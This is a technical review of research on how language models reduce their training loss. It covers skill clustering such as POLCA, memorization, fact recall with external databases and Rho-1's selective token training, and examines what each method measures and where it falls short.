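Gradients computed at the end of training show which parameters matter for a prediction at that point. Researchers can also group tokens by when and how their loss fell, since tokens that rely on the same newly learned skill should improve together.

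*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tried to recover known skills from a model's losses on an artificial reasoning task. The researchers trained a model ten times, each time on a different random mixture of the skills, and grouped the examples by their losses in the ten runs. This assigned 61% of the examples to the right skill, compared with 38% for the best grouping based on the model's internal representations. But making the mixtures required already knowing the skills, so the method would not work in this form on ordinary web text.

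Grouping tokens by their loss curves is also difficult when a token relies on several skills. Wang and colleagues fitted a single drop to each token's loss, but a token may improve alongside one group of tokens and later alongside another. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method for separating these improvements.

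#### Splitting a change in loss by direction

Training moves a model through a space with one dimension per parameter, and any step can be divided into movements along directions at right angles to one another. POLCA estimates how much each movement changed the loss on each token:

change due to a direction ≈ (gradient of the token's loss along it) × (distance moved along it).

The full formula adds a small correction for the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model moves 0.1 units along direction 1 and 0.2 along direction 2, and ignore curvature:

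| Token | Gradient along direction 1 | Gradient along direction 2 | Change due to direction 1 | Change due to direction 2 | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B | −4 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The divided changes show that A and C have nothing in common, while B shares one improvement with each. From the total alone, A and C look alike and B looks different.

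A model's parameters can move in millions of directions, so Kangaslahti and colleagues chose a few dozen. At regular points in training, they added the direction in which the average loss curved most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. The parameters can merely oscillate along such directions, so they dropped any along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

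For each remaining direction, they plotted a running total of each token's loss changes over training and clustered the resulting curves. Because they clustered each direction separately, a token could belong to several clusters. The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters and leaves out tokens that fit none, but the researchers have to set a minimum cluster size.

#### Adding three-digit numbers

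The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Each answer has four digits, and the researchers knew each digit's position and whether the model had to carry a 1 from the column to its right.

Clustering the undivided loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, because the model learned the four digits at different times, but it did not recover carrying. In the best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry. This is hardly better than chance, since 45% of the tens digits and 49.5% of the hundreds digits involve a carry when the digits are random.

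| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss between checkpoints | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The best POLCA cluster also contained 74% of the relevant carries among the tokens the clustering kept. POLCA had more chances to find a good cluster, since it had up to 50 directions to search and the undivided loss had only one set of curves. But luck can't explain a share of 97%, because every cluster had at least 150 tokens.

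Kangaslahti and colleagues still had the advantage of knowing the answer, which let them choose the clustering settings that worked best on this task and recognize the carrying cluster. On ordinary text, a researcher would have to pick out the meaningful clusters without that knowledge.

The skill of carrying could be found almost as well with random directions, so for that skill, splitting by direction mattered more than which directions were used. The choice of directions mattered much more for the late breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve's slope changes most, and count it as late if it comes after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the 36% shows that many clusters kept changing after the average loss had flattened, but not that they changed suddenly.

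#### English text

The second test used a 40-million-parameter transformer trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. The researchers followed 12,600 validation tokens along 30 directions and dropped four of the directions because the average loss rose along them.

The clusters they describe are mostly grammatical. One contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "her brother, a doctor", formed one cluster, and similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, formed another. The curves of these two clusters mirrored each other, so improving one kind of prediction tended to harm the other. Clustering the undivided loss revealed only a simpler skill, continuing a noun the tokenizer had split. Those clusters had breakthroughs only very early in training.

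The researchers' method for naming clusters favours grammar. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech, and a cluster got a simple label if one or two tags at some position covered 70% of its examples. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with such a label. The researchers then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre. A cluster of capital cities could at best be labelled "proper noun", and a cluster of arithmetic answers "number". Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that they probably discarded other meaningful clusters this way. It would also help to know how often random groups of tokens get a simple label, since nouns, prepositions and punctuation are so common.

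Each cluster had to contain at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, or 2.4%. If skills have the frequencies that the quantization model implies for Pythia, only the three most common are useful that often. Most skills would be far too rare to form a cluster, so the clusters are more likely to be broad families of predictions than single skills.

Larger samples would allow smaller clusters, but the method takes a lot of computation because it needs many model checkpoints and repeated calculations of the loss's curvature.

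### Units that are either on or off

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) used a method that, unlike POLCA, assumes a token either uses a skill or doesn't, and they measured how well this assumption fitted a trained model.

According to their theory, a model learns a quantum sooner if more examples need it and if the skills the model already has make it easier to learn. For example, a network that can square numbers can learn *x*⁸ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning it directly. The original quantization model includes only how many examples need the quantum.

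They tested the method on a transformer with about 29,000 parameters that turns numerals into words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". It learned from 300 numbers of up to six digits. For every output word and every stretch of training, they estimated how much the model's update reduced the loss on that word:

benefit = learning rate × (gradient of the word's loss · gradient of the average training loss).

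The dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The benefit is positive if the update that lowers the average loss also lowers the loss on this word, and negative if it raises it. In each layer of the network, they approximated these benefits by a sum of units:

benefit to word *e* at time *t* ≈ *a*₁(*e*)*ρ*₁(*t*) + *a*₂(*e*)*ρ*₂(*t*) + …

Each *a*(*e*) is 1 if the word uses the unit and 0 if it doesn't, and *ρ*(*t*) is the unit's benefit at time *t*, which can't be negative. The researchers added units until the next one would have explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer, which produced 13 units. With a limit of 1%, the same training run produced 22, so the number of units depends partly on the limit the researchers chose.

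#### How well the units fit

On words left out of the fit, the 13 units explained 53%, 53% and 45% of the variation in the three layers. The same number of unrestricted factors, which could apply to a word by degrees and could be negative, explained 79%, 75% and 78%. Part of this gap arises because the units could not represent negative benefits, which made up about a fifth of all benefits by size. A fit that allowed partial use of a unit but still ruled out negative benefits would show how much the on-or-off assumption reduces accuracy.

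The timing is better evidence for separate skills, because the fit did not force the units to appear at different times. Three units had nearly all their effect at the very start of training, and the rest followed at various points between about step 250 and step 1,500. The units' combined benefit had a correlation of 0.991 with the improvement on held-out words, but this shows little because the benefits are themselves estimates of loss reduction.

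Minniti and colleagues also built a smaller network from the units. It chose the same next word as the original network 85% of the time, but got only 46% of whole numbers right, while the original got 70%.

A program named each unit by searching a fixed list of properties for the one or two that best matched the words using that unit, then checked the match on other words. The match was scored with F1, which is 1 when a description picks out exactly the right words and lower when it includes wrong ones or misses right ones. The median was 0.70. Some descriptions were odd combinations, such as "after sequence start or 3-digit input". A unit with such a description may mix several computations, or the list may lack the property that the unit depends on.

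#### Does this support discrete skills?

The clearest support comes from an artificial task in which each answer combines two parity problems. The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits with neither problem learned, 0.5 bits with one learned, and zero with both. In the example Minniti and colleagues show, the network learned one problem by step 750 and the other only around step 12,550, and its loss stayed near 0.5 bits for most of the time in between. The loss on a polygenic token should follow this pattern if skills are discrete.

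The evidence from naming numbers is weaker. The method requires the units to be on or off, and they come from a single training run, so another run might produce different ones. Naming numbers also follows a short list of exact rules, while much ordinary text has none. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on natural language, and they leave open whether more complex skills develop gradually. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* proposes that they do, with a network improving many quanta in parallel.

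### Each skill's share of the loss reduction

None of these methods measures how much each skill contributes to the total loss reduction. Michaud and colleagues clustered only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats. An untrained model has a loss of about 10.8 nats on each of these tokens, so they account for a good part of the reduction since the start of training. But they have almost no loss left, so the clusters can't show which skills bring the later gains or which skills distinguish a larger model from a smaller one.

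POLCA comes closer because it measures changes in nats, but it ignores movement outside the chosen directions. In the English experiment, the researchers also excluded more than half of the tokens for a typical direction because movement along it had raised their loss. Adding up the clusters would therefore count many of the decreases in loss but omit the increases that offset them. In the models that Mircea and colleagues trained, increases on some tokens cancelled about 90% of the decreases on others late in training.

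Even perfect measurements would not always determine each skill's share of the loss reduction. In the task that combines two parity problems, the first problem the network learns lowers the loss by 0.31 bits and the second by 0.5 bits, so either skill can account for 38% or 62% of the reduction, depending on the order. Averaging over the possible orders would be a convention and would not describe any particular training run.

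Dividing the loss among groups of tokens avoids this problem. If the clusters don't overlap and all the remaining tokens form one more group, the groups' contributions add up exactly to the fall in average loss. They would show how much the model improved on, say, continuing number sequences, but that improvement might come from several skills, some of which also help predict tokens in other groups.

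## Names, facts, formatting and memorized text

Because a fall in loss divides exactly among groups of tokens, it should be easy to check whether models improve mainly by memorizing. One would mark every name, fact and line break in a test text and add up the improvement on each. But "memorizing" can mean several kinds of learning, and they lower the loss on held-out text in different places:

| What the model has learned | Example | Where it lowers held-out loss |
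|---|---|---|
| A passage, word for word | The text of a software licence | Where the same passage appears again |
| A fact | Napoleon was born in 1769 | Where text relies on the fact, in any wording |
| A formatting convention | A bracket closes after the year in a citation | In any text that follows the convention, on any subject |

The categories overlap. A model might predict "1769" because it has memorized an encyclopedia sentence or because it can recall Napoleon's year of birth in any sentence, and the loss would be the same.

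### Word-for-word recall

Memorizing a passage lowers held-out loss only if the held-out text also contains that passage. Suppose memorizing some passages lowers their mean loss from 2.5 nats to 0.1. If they make up 1% of the held-out text, the average loss falls by 0.024 nats.

The Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters differed by 0.25 nats in loss in Kim's figures. For word-for-word recall to explain half of that gap, about 5% of the test tokens would have to be in passages that only the larger model had memorized. That would be a lot for a test set without copies of training documents. But removing copied documents still leaves short passages that many documents share, such as licences, cookie notices and Bible verses, and memorizing these does help a model predict new documents.

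In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized passages through the training of Pythia models. They counted a sequence as memorized if the final model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly when always choosing the most probable token. They called a memorized sequence "recited" if it occurred more than five times in the training text and "recollected" otherwise. They compared 32 sequences of each type with 64 that the model had not memorized, half from each frequency range.

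In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on comparison sequences by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences had diverged by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct on more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost double the share in the comparison group. Scores on a test of basic grammar reached their first plateau at about the same time, so the model was memorizing text while it was still learning grammar.

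The early separation is odd for the recollected sequences. If the training text is in random order, a sequence that occurs at most five times has less than a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1% of training. The model must have predicted most of these sequences unusually well before training on them, perhaps because they contain common phrases or resemble other documents. Some of what the definition counts as memorization may therefore be ordinary prediction of easy text.

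Eichin and colleagues also estimated how closely a training step on each sequence would follow the direction that lowers that sequence's loss. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, recited sequences scored 0.3 to 0.4, recollected ones about 0.25 and the comparison group about 0.18. Training on other text tended to raise the loss on recited sequences, which may be why they needed so many repetitions. It had little effect on recollected ones.

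When the researchers set a very small number of influential parameters to zero, the model could reproduce almost none of the memorized sequences, but its loss on the comparison sequences changed by less than 0.1 nats. This suggests that a model can lose its word-for-word recall and still predict other text about as well. However, 0.1 nats is not negligible next to the 0.25 nats that separated two sizes of Pythia, and the comparison sequences also came from the training text. A better test would measure the loss on held-out text before and after setting the parameters to zero.

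Eichin and colleagues also found that the loss on the comparison sequences came closer to the loss on the memorized ones as models grew. Larger models therefore improved on text they could not reproduce verbatim, though some of that improvement could come from memorizing parts of it.

### Names and function words

Some evidence about names comes from research comparing models' surprisal with human reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. The lower a model's perplexity, the worse its surprisal matched the reading times.

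They then looked at which words caused the mismatch. The reading times predicted from larger models' surprisal were too short for named entities, such as people and places, and too long for function words, such as conjunctions and modal verbs like "could". A regression converts surprisal into reading time with one formula for all words. If surprisal on names drops sharply while people still read names slowly, the formula changes, and so do its predictions for other words. The error on function words therefore doesn't mean that larger models predicted them worse.

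Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorize sequences from their training text, which makes names easier to predict for them than for human readers. That would explain the result, but a larger model could also predict a name from a description of the person or copy it from earlier in the text. Errors in predicted reading time can't be converted into nats, so they don't show what share of the loss reduction comes from names.

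The amount of training data seems to matter more than model size for this mismatch. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, varied both and found that most models of contemporary size matched human readers best after about two billion training tokens. More training made the match worse. Pythia reaches two billion tokens at about step 1,000, and by roughly that point the loss on recollected sequences had separated from the rest. Induction heads also form within the first few billion tokens, so the timing is as consistent with improved use of context as with memorization.

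To measure how much names contribute, one would tag them in a held-out text and add up the fall in loss on each. First and later mentions need separate totals, because a model can repeat a name without knowing anything about the person. Suppose a surname appears five times in an article. A small model has a loss of 9 nats on the first mention and 1 nat on each later one, for a total of 13. A larger model has a loss of 8 nats on the first mention and 0.3 on each later one, for a total of 9.2. Later mentions account for 2.8 of the 3.8 nats by which the loss falls.

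### Formatting

Line breaks, markup, indentation and punctuation are common, and many follow rules that even a small model can learn. They probably account for a sizeable part of the early fall in loss, when a model goes from giving every token about the same probability to predicting the most common patterns.

Formatting tokens can add little to later loss reductions if the model already predicts them well. Suppose formatting makes up 20% of a text's tokens and a small model's mean loss on them is 0.3 nats. Predicting every formatting token perfectly would then lower the average loss by only 0.06 nats. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that the tokens that had stopped improving were mostly function words and punctuation, though they did not measure how much punctuation contributed to the fall in loss. Wang and colleagues compared when models learn code, books and web pages, which doesn't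 show formatting's share either.

Formatting tokens also differ a lot in difficulty. A closing quotation mark has to follow an opening one eventually, but the model must keep track of the speech to predict when. A line break at the end of a paragraph depends on whether the writer has finished a point. In text extracted from a printed page, line breaks may depend on the column width, which the model has to infer. A single total for formatting tokens would combine simple patterns with predictions that depend on following the text.

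As with names, formatting's share of tokens depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits eight spaces of indentation into eight tokens instead of one, that share rises and the mean loss falls, because each space after the first is easy to predict.

### Recalling facts in new wording

A fact helps a model predict new text only if the model can recall it in sentences unlike those it trained on. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied when this happens, using artificial sequences of 50 tokens. Each sequence contained one of 100 facts, a pair of tokens that always went together, like a country and its capital. The rest was random filler from one of ten templates. Depending on the experiment, the templates differed in the statistics of the filler, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both.

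Each fact appeared in one to nine of the ten templates during training. The small transformers always learned to complete a fact in the templates where it had appeared. If it had appeared in very few templates, they sometimes failed to complete it in the others, and for some kinds of template, further training never fixed this. A greater variety of templates slowed learning at first but improved recall in the end.

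A lack of variety could also make learning facts and learning the patterns around them interfere with each other. When the templates had different statistics and each fact appeared in only one or two of them, long training made the model worse at continuing the filler in new combinations of fact and template, probably because it had linked each fact to the filler around it.

In these experiments, the training text determined whether a model could use a fact only in its original setting or in any setting. Real text is messier, but the result suggests that learning a fact from a single wording may reduce held-out loss only slightly unless that wording recurs.

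#### Frequent facts

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, recalled 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages at many points in training. They measured each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contained both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris".

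The probability of a correct answer correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency at 10,000 steps. The correlation had reached 0.95 by 30,000 steps and was 0.93 after 400,000 steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly after 50,000 steps, or 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved afterwards.

If average loss kept falling after that point, as it usually does, learning to answer these questions can't explain much of the decline. Learning rarer facts still could, since most of the test facts are well known. The model may also have given higher probability to answers it already ranked first, which lowers the loss without changing accuracy.

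The correlation is less useful for predicting individual facts. The best frequency cutoff in English, 108 documents, correctly predicted whether the model would recall a fact in 82% of cases. But the model recalled about 80% of the facts, so predicting recall every time would have been almost as accurate.

In other languages, the model sometimes correctly answered questions about facts that rarely appeared in that language. In Catalan, it correctly answered 384 questions about facts whose frequency was below the best cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. This transfer was largely limited to relations involving names and seemed stronger for languages that use the Latin alphabet. This is some evidence that learning a fact from some sentences can help the model with other sentences. But names often have the same spelling in Catalan and English, so the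 model may have needed to transfer little more than a link between two strings.

### Moving facts into a database

A group at Cornell University tried to separate facts from the rest of language modelling by training models to look facts up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe the method:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of passages. Each fact had an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769.
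2. The researchers used these examples, after removing doubtful ones, to train a smaller model that marked facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
3. They inserted a lookup before each fact in the text. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" became "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769".
4. They trained models on this text for eight epochs, or complete passes. The loss left out the value inside the brackets, so the model had no reason to memorize it. The date after the brackets still counted, but the model could copy it.
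5. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on the same text without lookups.

In use, a model writes a request such as "Napoleon, birth date", and a program returns the value for the closest match in the database. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 held-out Wikipedia passages, or about 245,000 tokens.

#### Three ways to measure perplexity

Comparing the two kinds of model is difficult because one of them receives outside help. Zhao and colleagues used three measures, all of which average over the tokens of the original text:

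| Measure | Lookup requests | Returned values | Losses that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Taken from the marked text | Always correct | Original text only |
| Dynamic | Written by the model, at positions taken from the marked text | Whatever the database returns | Original text only |
| Normalized | Taken from the marked text | Always correct | Original text and lookup requests |

The static measure gives the model the correct fact at no added loss. The request is also a hint, since a request for Napoleon's birthplace indicates that the next word is probably a place. The dynamic measure includes failed lookups, but the model still gets a signal that a fact comes next, and neither that signal nor the request it writes adds to its loss.

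Only the normalized measure includes the loss on the lookup. This loss rises if the model gives a low probability to starting a lookup at that point or to any token of the request. The measure still excludes the loss on the returned value. This is reasonable if the database would have returned that value, because it then comes from an outside source and not from the model. But the measure takes the correct value from the marked test passage, whether or not the database contains it, so the score is somewhat optimistic.

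The normalized measure is also too strict in one respect, because it counts only the probability of producing the original text with one particular set of lookups. A model could produce the same text with a differently worded request or without a lookup, so the measured probability can't be higher than the total probability of producing the text in any way.

#### The gains in nats

Zhao and colleagues report that lookups lowered dynamic perplexity by 1.98 points on average. The same number of points can represent very different changes in loss. A drop of 2 points is 0.15 nats from a perplexity of 14.1 and 0.30 nats from 7.7. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, a later version of the paper, give the perplexity of each model, and taking logarithms converts the gains to nats:

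| Design and size | Perplexity without lookups | Loss without lookups (nats) | Gain, dynamic (nats) | Gain, normalized (nats) | Gain, static (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 14.1 | 2.65 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 12.2 | 2.50 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 8.5 | 2.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 7.7 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

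The two designs use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't comparable with each other.

When models receive correct facts and the loss on their requests for those facts is excluded, the loss falls by about 0.4 nats. Including the requests adds about 0.15 nats per token of text, which leaves a normalized gain of 0.23 to 0.28 nats, or 10% to 11% of the original loss. The dynamic gain also excludes the requests, yet it is smaller than the normalized gain for three of the four models, so failed lookups reduce the gain for these models more than including the requests would.

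Letting a trained model look facts up reduces only the loss that remains after training, so these gains don't measure how much of the earlier fall in loss came from memorizing facts. A model that had memorized every fact perfectly would gain nothing from a database, even if memorization had produced much of its improvement during training.

#### Does size help less when facts are free?

The same perplexities are a better test of whether larger models improve by storing more facts. If so, increasing a model's size should help much less when the model gets the facts from an external source.

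| Change in size | Fall in loss without lookups (nats) | Fall with lookups, normalized (nats) | Fall with lookups, static (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from 124 to 355 million parameters | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2, from 176 to 382 million | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.109 |

The larger models improved by about as much with lookups as without them. In the static measure, models of both sizes can copy nearly every marked fact, so almost all of the improvement must come from other tokens. The similar improvement without lookups suggests that most of that gain also came from something other than the marked facts.

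Rounding could change each of these falls in loss by 0.01 to 0.02 nats, which is too little to hide a large contribution from facts. But a model that doesn't store facts may use the spare capacity to improve elsewhere, which could offset a contribution from facts in the ordinary models. All four model sizes are also very small. When the 382-million-parameter model without lookups generated short biographies, only 14% of its factual claims were correct. Models that store so few facts can't show how much facts contribute in a model with room for millions of them.

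In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a version in which the model searches with a list of numbers from its internal state instead of a written request. They tested it on Simple English Wikipedia because the full Wikipedia already contains most of its facts in other words. For models trained only on Wikipedia, dynamic perplexity was 11.8 with lookups and 14.4 without them at 135 million parameters, and 10.5 with lookups and 14.0 without them at 360 million.

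The larger model's advantage over the smaller one was therefore 0.12 nats with lookups and only 0.03 without them. This again suggests that larger models do more than store more facts, but part of their advantage may be that they search better. Feldman and colleagues note that their dynamic measure has its own complications, although a worst-case analysis did not change their conclusions.

#### From Wikipedia to ordinary pretraining

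Wikipedia consists largely of names, dates and places, so the gain from looking up facts should be larger there than on most text. Feldman and colleagues marked about 240 million facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, or one for every 12 or 13 tokens. Adding 90 billion tokens of educational web pages brought the total to about 2.2 billion facts, so the web pages had about one fact for every 46 tokens. If each fact lowered the loss by the same amount, the gain per token would be roughly a quarter as large on the web pages as on Wikipedia. Code, fiction and forum posts might have even fewer facts per token.

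The count also depends on how researchers define a fact. For the same Wikipedia text, Zhao and colleagues' database had 54.6 million facts, and a version that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt had about 145 million. Feldman and colleagues' own method, which accepts phrases that don't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, found 240 million. Some of the difference may come from how the databases count repeated facts, but under a broader definition, more of the loss would count as loss on facts.

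The largest models can store far more facts than these small ones, and they train on trillions of tokens. They may already have learned the common facts, so facts could account for more of their past improvement and less of their remaining loss. Further gains might come from rarer facts.

### Stored strings or knowledge of the world

Even if we knew exactly how much of the loss reduction came from facts, researchers would still disagree about what that meant. On one view, a fact is a stored string that lowers the loss only where a text states it, so a model that improves by collecting facts is becoming a larger reference book. Zhao and colleagues argue along these lines. They distinguish common knowledge, such as that Napoleon had a mother and a birthplace, from specific knowledge, such as his mother's name and the town where he was born. In their account, common knowledge applies in many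 contexts, whereas specific knowledge doesn't transfer and takes up a disproportionate amount of the model's capacity.

The opposing view is that a model can't predict text well without representing the world that text describes, including particular people and places. Knowing some facts also lets a model infer others. A model that can recall that Napoleon was born in August 1769 and can subtract could predict that he was 45 at the Battle of Waterloo in June 1815, even if it had never read his age there. Knowing the birth date would then lower the loss on sentences that don't mention it.

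The disagreement is about how much text depends on facts in this indirect way. If very little does, one can remove facts from a model without affecting its other predictions. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The loss on the facts fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high when the facts were excluded from the training loss. The loss on the surrounding words was about the same in both cases, so memorizing the facts did not visibly help the models predict the rest of the text.

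This supports the idea that facts are stored as strings, but it was an easy test of that idea because the authors were fictional. Nothing else the model had read depended on their birthplaces or book titles, whereas real people and places appear in many documents whose details constrain one another.

A second result shows how hard it is to separate facts from general patterns. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database, their 382-million-parameter model still completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model. In Feldman and colleagues' version, which marks more facts, the 360-million-parameter model completed 27.4% correctly without the database, compared with 46.3% for the ordinary model.

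These models had little reason to memorize the marked facts, yet they got more than half as many statements right as models that did. Some facts probably escaped the marking. Others are easy to guess from general patterns. For example, someone with a Japanese name who plays for a Japanese club is probably Japanese. The loss on a fact therefore has a part that general patterns can remove and a part that requires knowing the fact itself. Similarly, the loss on "Warsaw" fell in steps as a model learned more about Marie Curie.

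### Text about unfamiliar people

A first measurement of how much a larger model gains by recalling facts would need no new training. Feldman and colleagues are releasing their markings of facts in Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web pages. One could run the same marking program on a recent held-out text, measure the loss of a small and a large open model on the marked facts and on everything else, and calculate how much each group contributes to the difference in loss between the models. The contribution from marked facts would be an upper limit on the gain from recall, because part of it would come from better guesses and from copying.

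Testing models on text about people and places absent from their training data would help separate recall from guessing. Suppose a large model's mean loss is 0.30 nats lower than a small model's on articles about well-known people, and 0.20 nats lower on similar articles about people who became known after both models' training ended. The large model can't have memorized facts about the newly known people. If the articles are otherwise equally difficult, about two thirds of its advantage on the well-known people would come from something other than memorized facts, such as better predictions of how careers and biographies usually go.

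The recent articles would need careful matching, since they may differ in style and subject from those in the training text. A profile of a new politician still mentions old parties, cities and wars, which a model may have learned many facts about, so the test should report the loss on details about the new person separately. Biographies of invented people would avoid the problem of dates, but they might follow stereotypes that make them too easy to predict.

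Neither comparison would show whether learning a fact helps a model predict sentences that don't state it. To test this, one could choose several thousand real people and train two models, one on the full text and one on a version that replaces every document mentioning them with another of the same kind. One could then compare the models' predictions on new text about these people. If the first model did better only on details such as birth dates and birthplaces, the facts would be behaving as stored strings. If it also did better on the reasons these people gave for their decisions, the consequences of what they did, or their ages at later events, then learning about them would have improved its predictions more widely.

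## What changes when training favours some tokens

An exact division of the fall in loss among tokens shows where a model improved, but not what caused the improvement. If function words supply 29% of the fall, the fall might shrink by much less than 29%, or much more, if the model were never trained to predict them. Predictions for all tokens use the same parameters, so a training step on one token changes the predictions of many others. Training on "the" might help a model predict the noun that follows, or it might use up capacity that would have reduced the loss more on rare names.

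Researchers can test this by changing the training signal. The usual way is to give each token a weight *w*:

training loss = (*w*₁ × loss₁ + *w*₂ × loss₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

Ordinary pretraining gives every token a weight of 1 in the loss. If a token's weight is 0, the model still uses it as context for later tokens but isn't trained to predict it. Zhao and colleagues left fact values out of the loss in this way. When two training runs differ only in their token weights, a repeatable difference on the same held-out text must come from those weights.

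### Selective language modeling

*Rho-1*, which sorted tokens by whether their loss fell, rose or stayed put, also proposed training only on the tokens that a model can usefully learn. It calls this selective language modeling:

1. Train a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text. For mathematics, this was 0.5 billion tokens, partly written by GPT models and partly chosen by people.
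2. Compute each token's excess loss, which is the current loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model.
3. In each batch, rank the tokens by excess loss and train only on the top fraction.

Here is an invented example with four tokens from a forum post about calculus, keeping the top half:

| Token | Current loss (nats) | Reference loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Used for training? |
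|---|---|---|---|---|
| "77" in a username | 9.0 | 9.2 | −0.2 | No |
| "derivative" | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| "of" after "derivative" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| "2" in "the derivative of *x*² is 2*x*" | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | Yes |

Ordinary training would average all four losses, and the username would make up 61% of the total. Selective training averages only the losses on "derivative" and "2". Selecting the tokens with the highest current loss would have kept the username, but the username's excess loss is low because the reference model can't predict it either. Once the model's loss on "2" falls to 0.3 nats, the excess loss on that token is zero and selective training uses other tokens instead.

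A token can have a high reference loss because it is unpredictable or because the reference model wasn't trained on similar text. A reference model trained on mathematics, for example, would have a high loss on the name of a minor official, even though another model could learn it. The score therefore favours tokens that resemble the reference collection as well as tokens that are learnable.

#### Results in mathematics and on general text

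*Rho-1* continued the training of two existing models, TinyLlama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of mathematics and science:

| Model | Before further training | After ordinary training | After selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 13.4% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 52.0% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

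TinyLlama was trained to predict 60% of the tokens and Mistral 70%. Both models still processed all 15 billion tokens because the unselected ones served as context. Dropping 40% of the targets therefore doesn't reduce computation by 40%.

Selective training improved some scores much more than others. TinyLlama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 29.8% with selective training and 6.4% with ordinary training. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, its accuracy was 24.7% and 23.0% respectively. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same 69,000 worked solutions, selective training's advantage on GSM8K shrank from 23.4 to 8.0 percentage points for TinyLlama and from 24.0 to 3.8 for Mistral. Much of the original advantage apparently came from something a short course of worked solutions could also teach, such as familiarity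 with how they are laid out.

In the general experiment, TinyLlama was trained on 80 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. The reference model had been trained on 1.9 billion tokens from datasets made up mostly of instructions and answers. *Rho-1* reports an average gain across 15 tests of 6.8% over ordinary training, with gains above 10% in code and mathematics.

#### The influence of the reference text

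The selectively trained models benefited indirectly from the reference collection, which the ordinary models never had access to. These comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of better selection from the effect of extra information about the desired text.

A second experiment comes closer to separating the effect of token selection from that of the special collection. The researchers trained the reference model only on the same mathematical web pages as the main model. They then kept the tokens on which the reference model had a low loss and concentrated its probability on few alternatives. Average accuracy on six of the tests rose from 21.5% to 24.8%. With the special collection, the average was 44.1%, an improvement of 22.6 points. Selection without the collection produced 3.3 points, or about 15% of that improvement.

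This comparison is rough because the two experiments scored tokens differently. The 24.8% is also the best of 21 combinations of scoring rule and selection ratio, so it is somewhat optimistic. When the researchers used either score alone to select half the tokens, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. Most of the large gain in mathematics therefore probably came from steering the model towards text like the reference collection. Ordinary training on the web pages plus the reference collection would be a fairer baseline.

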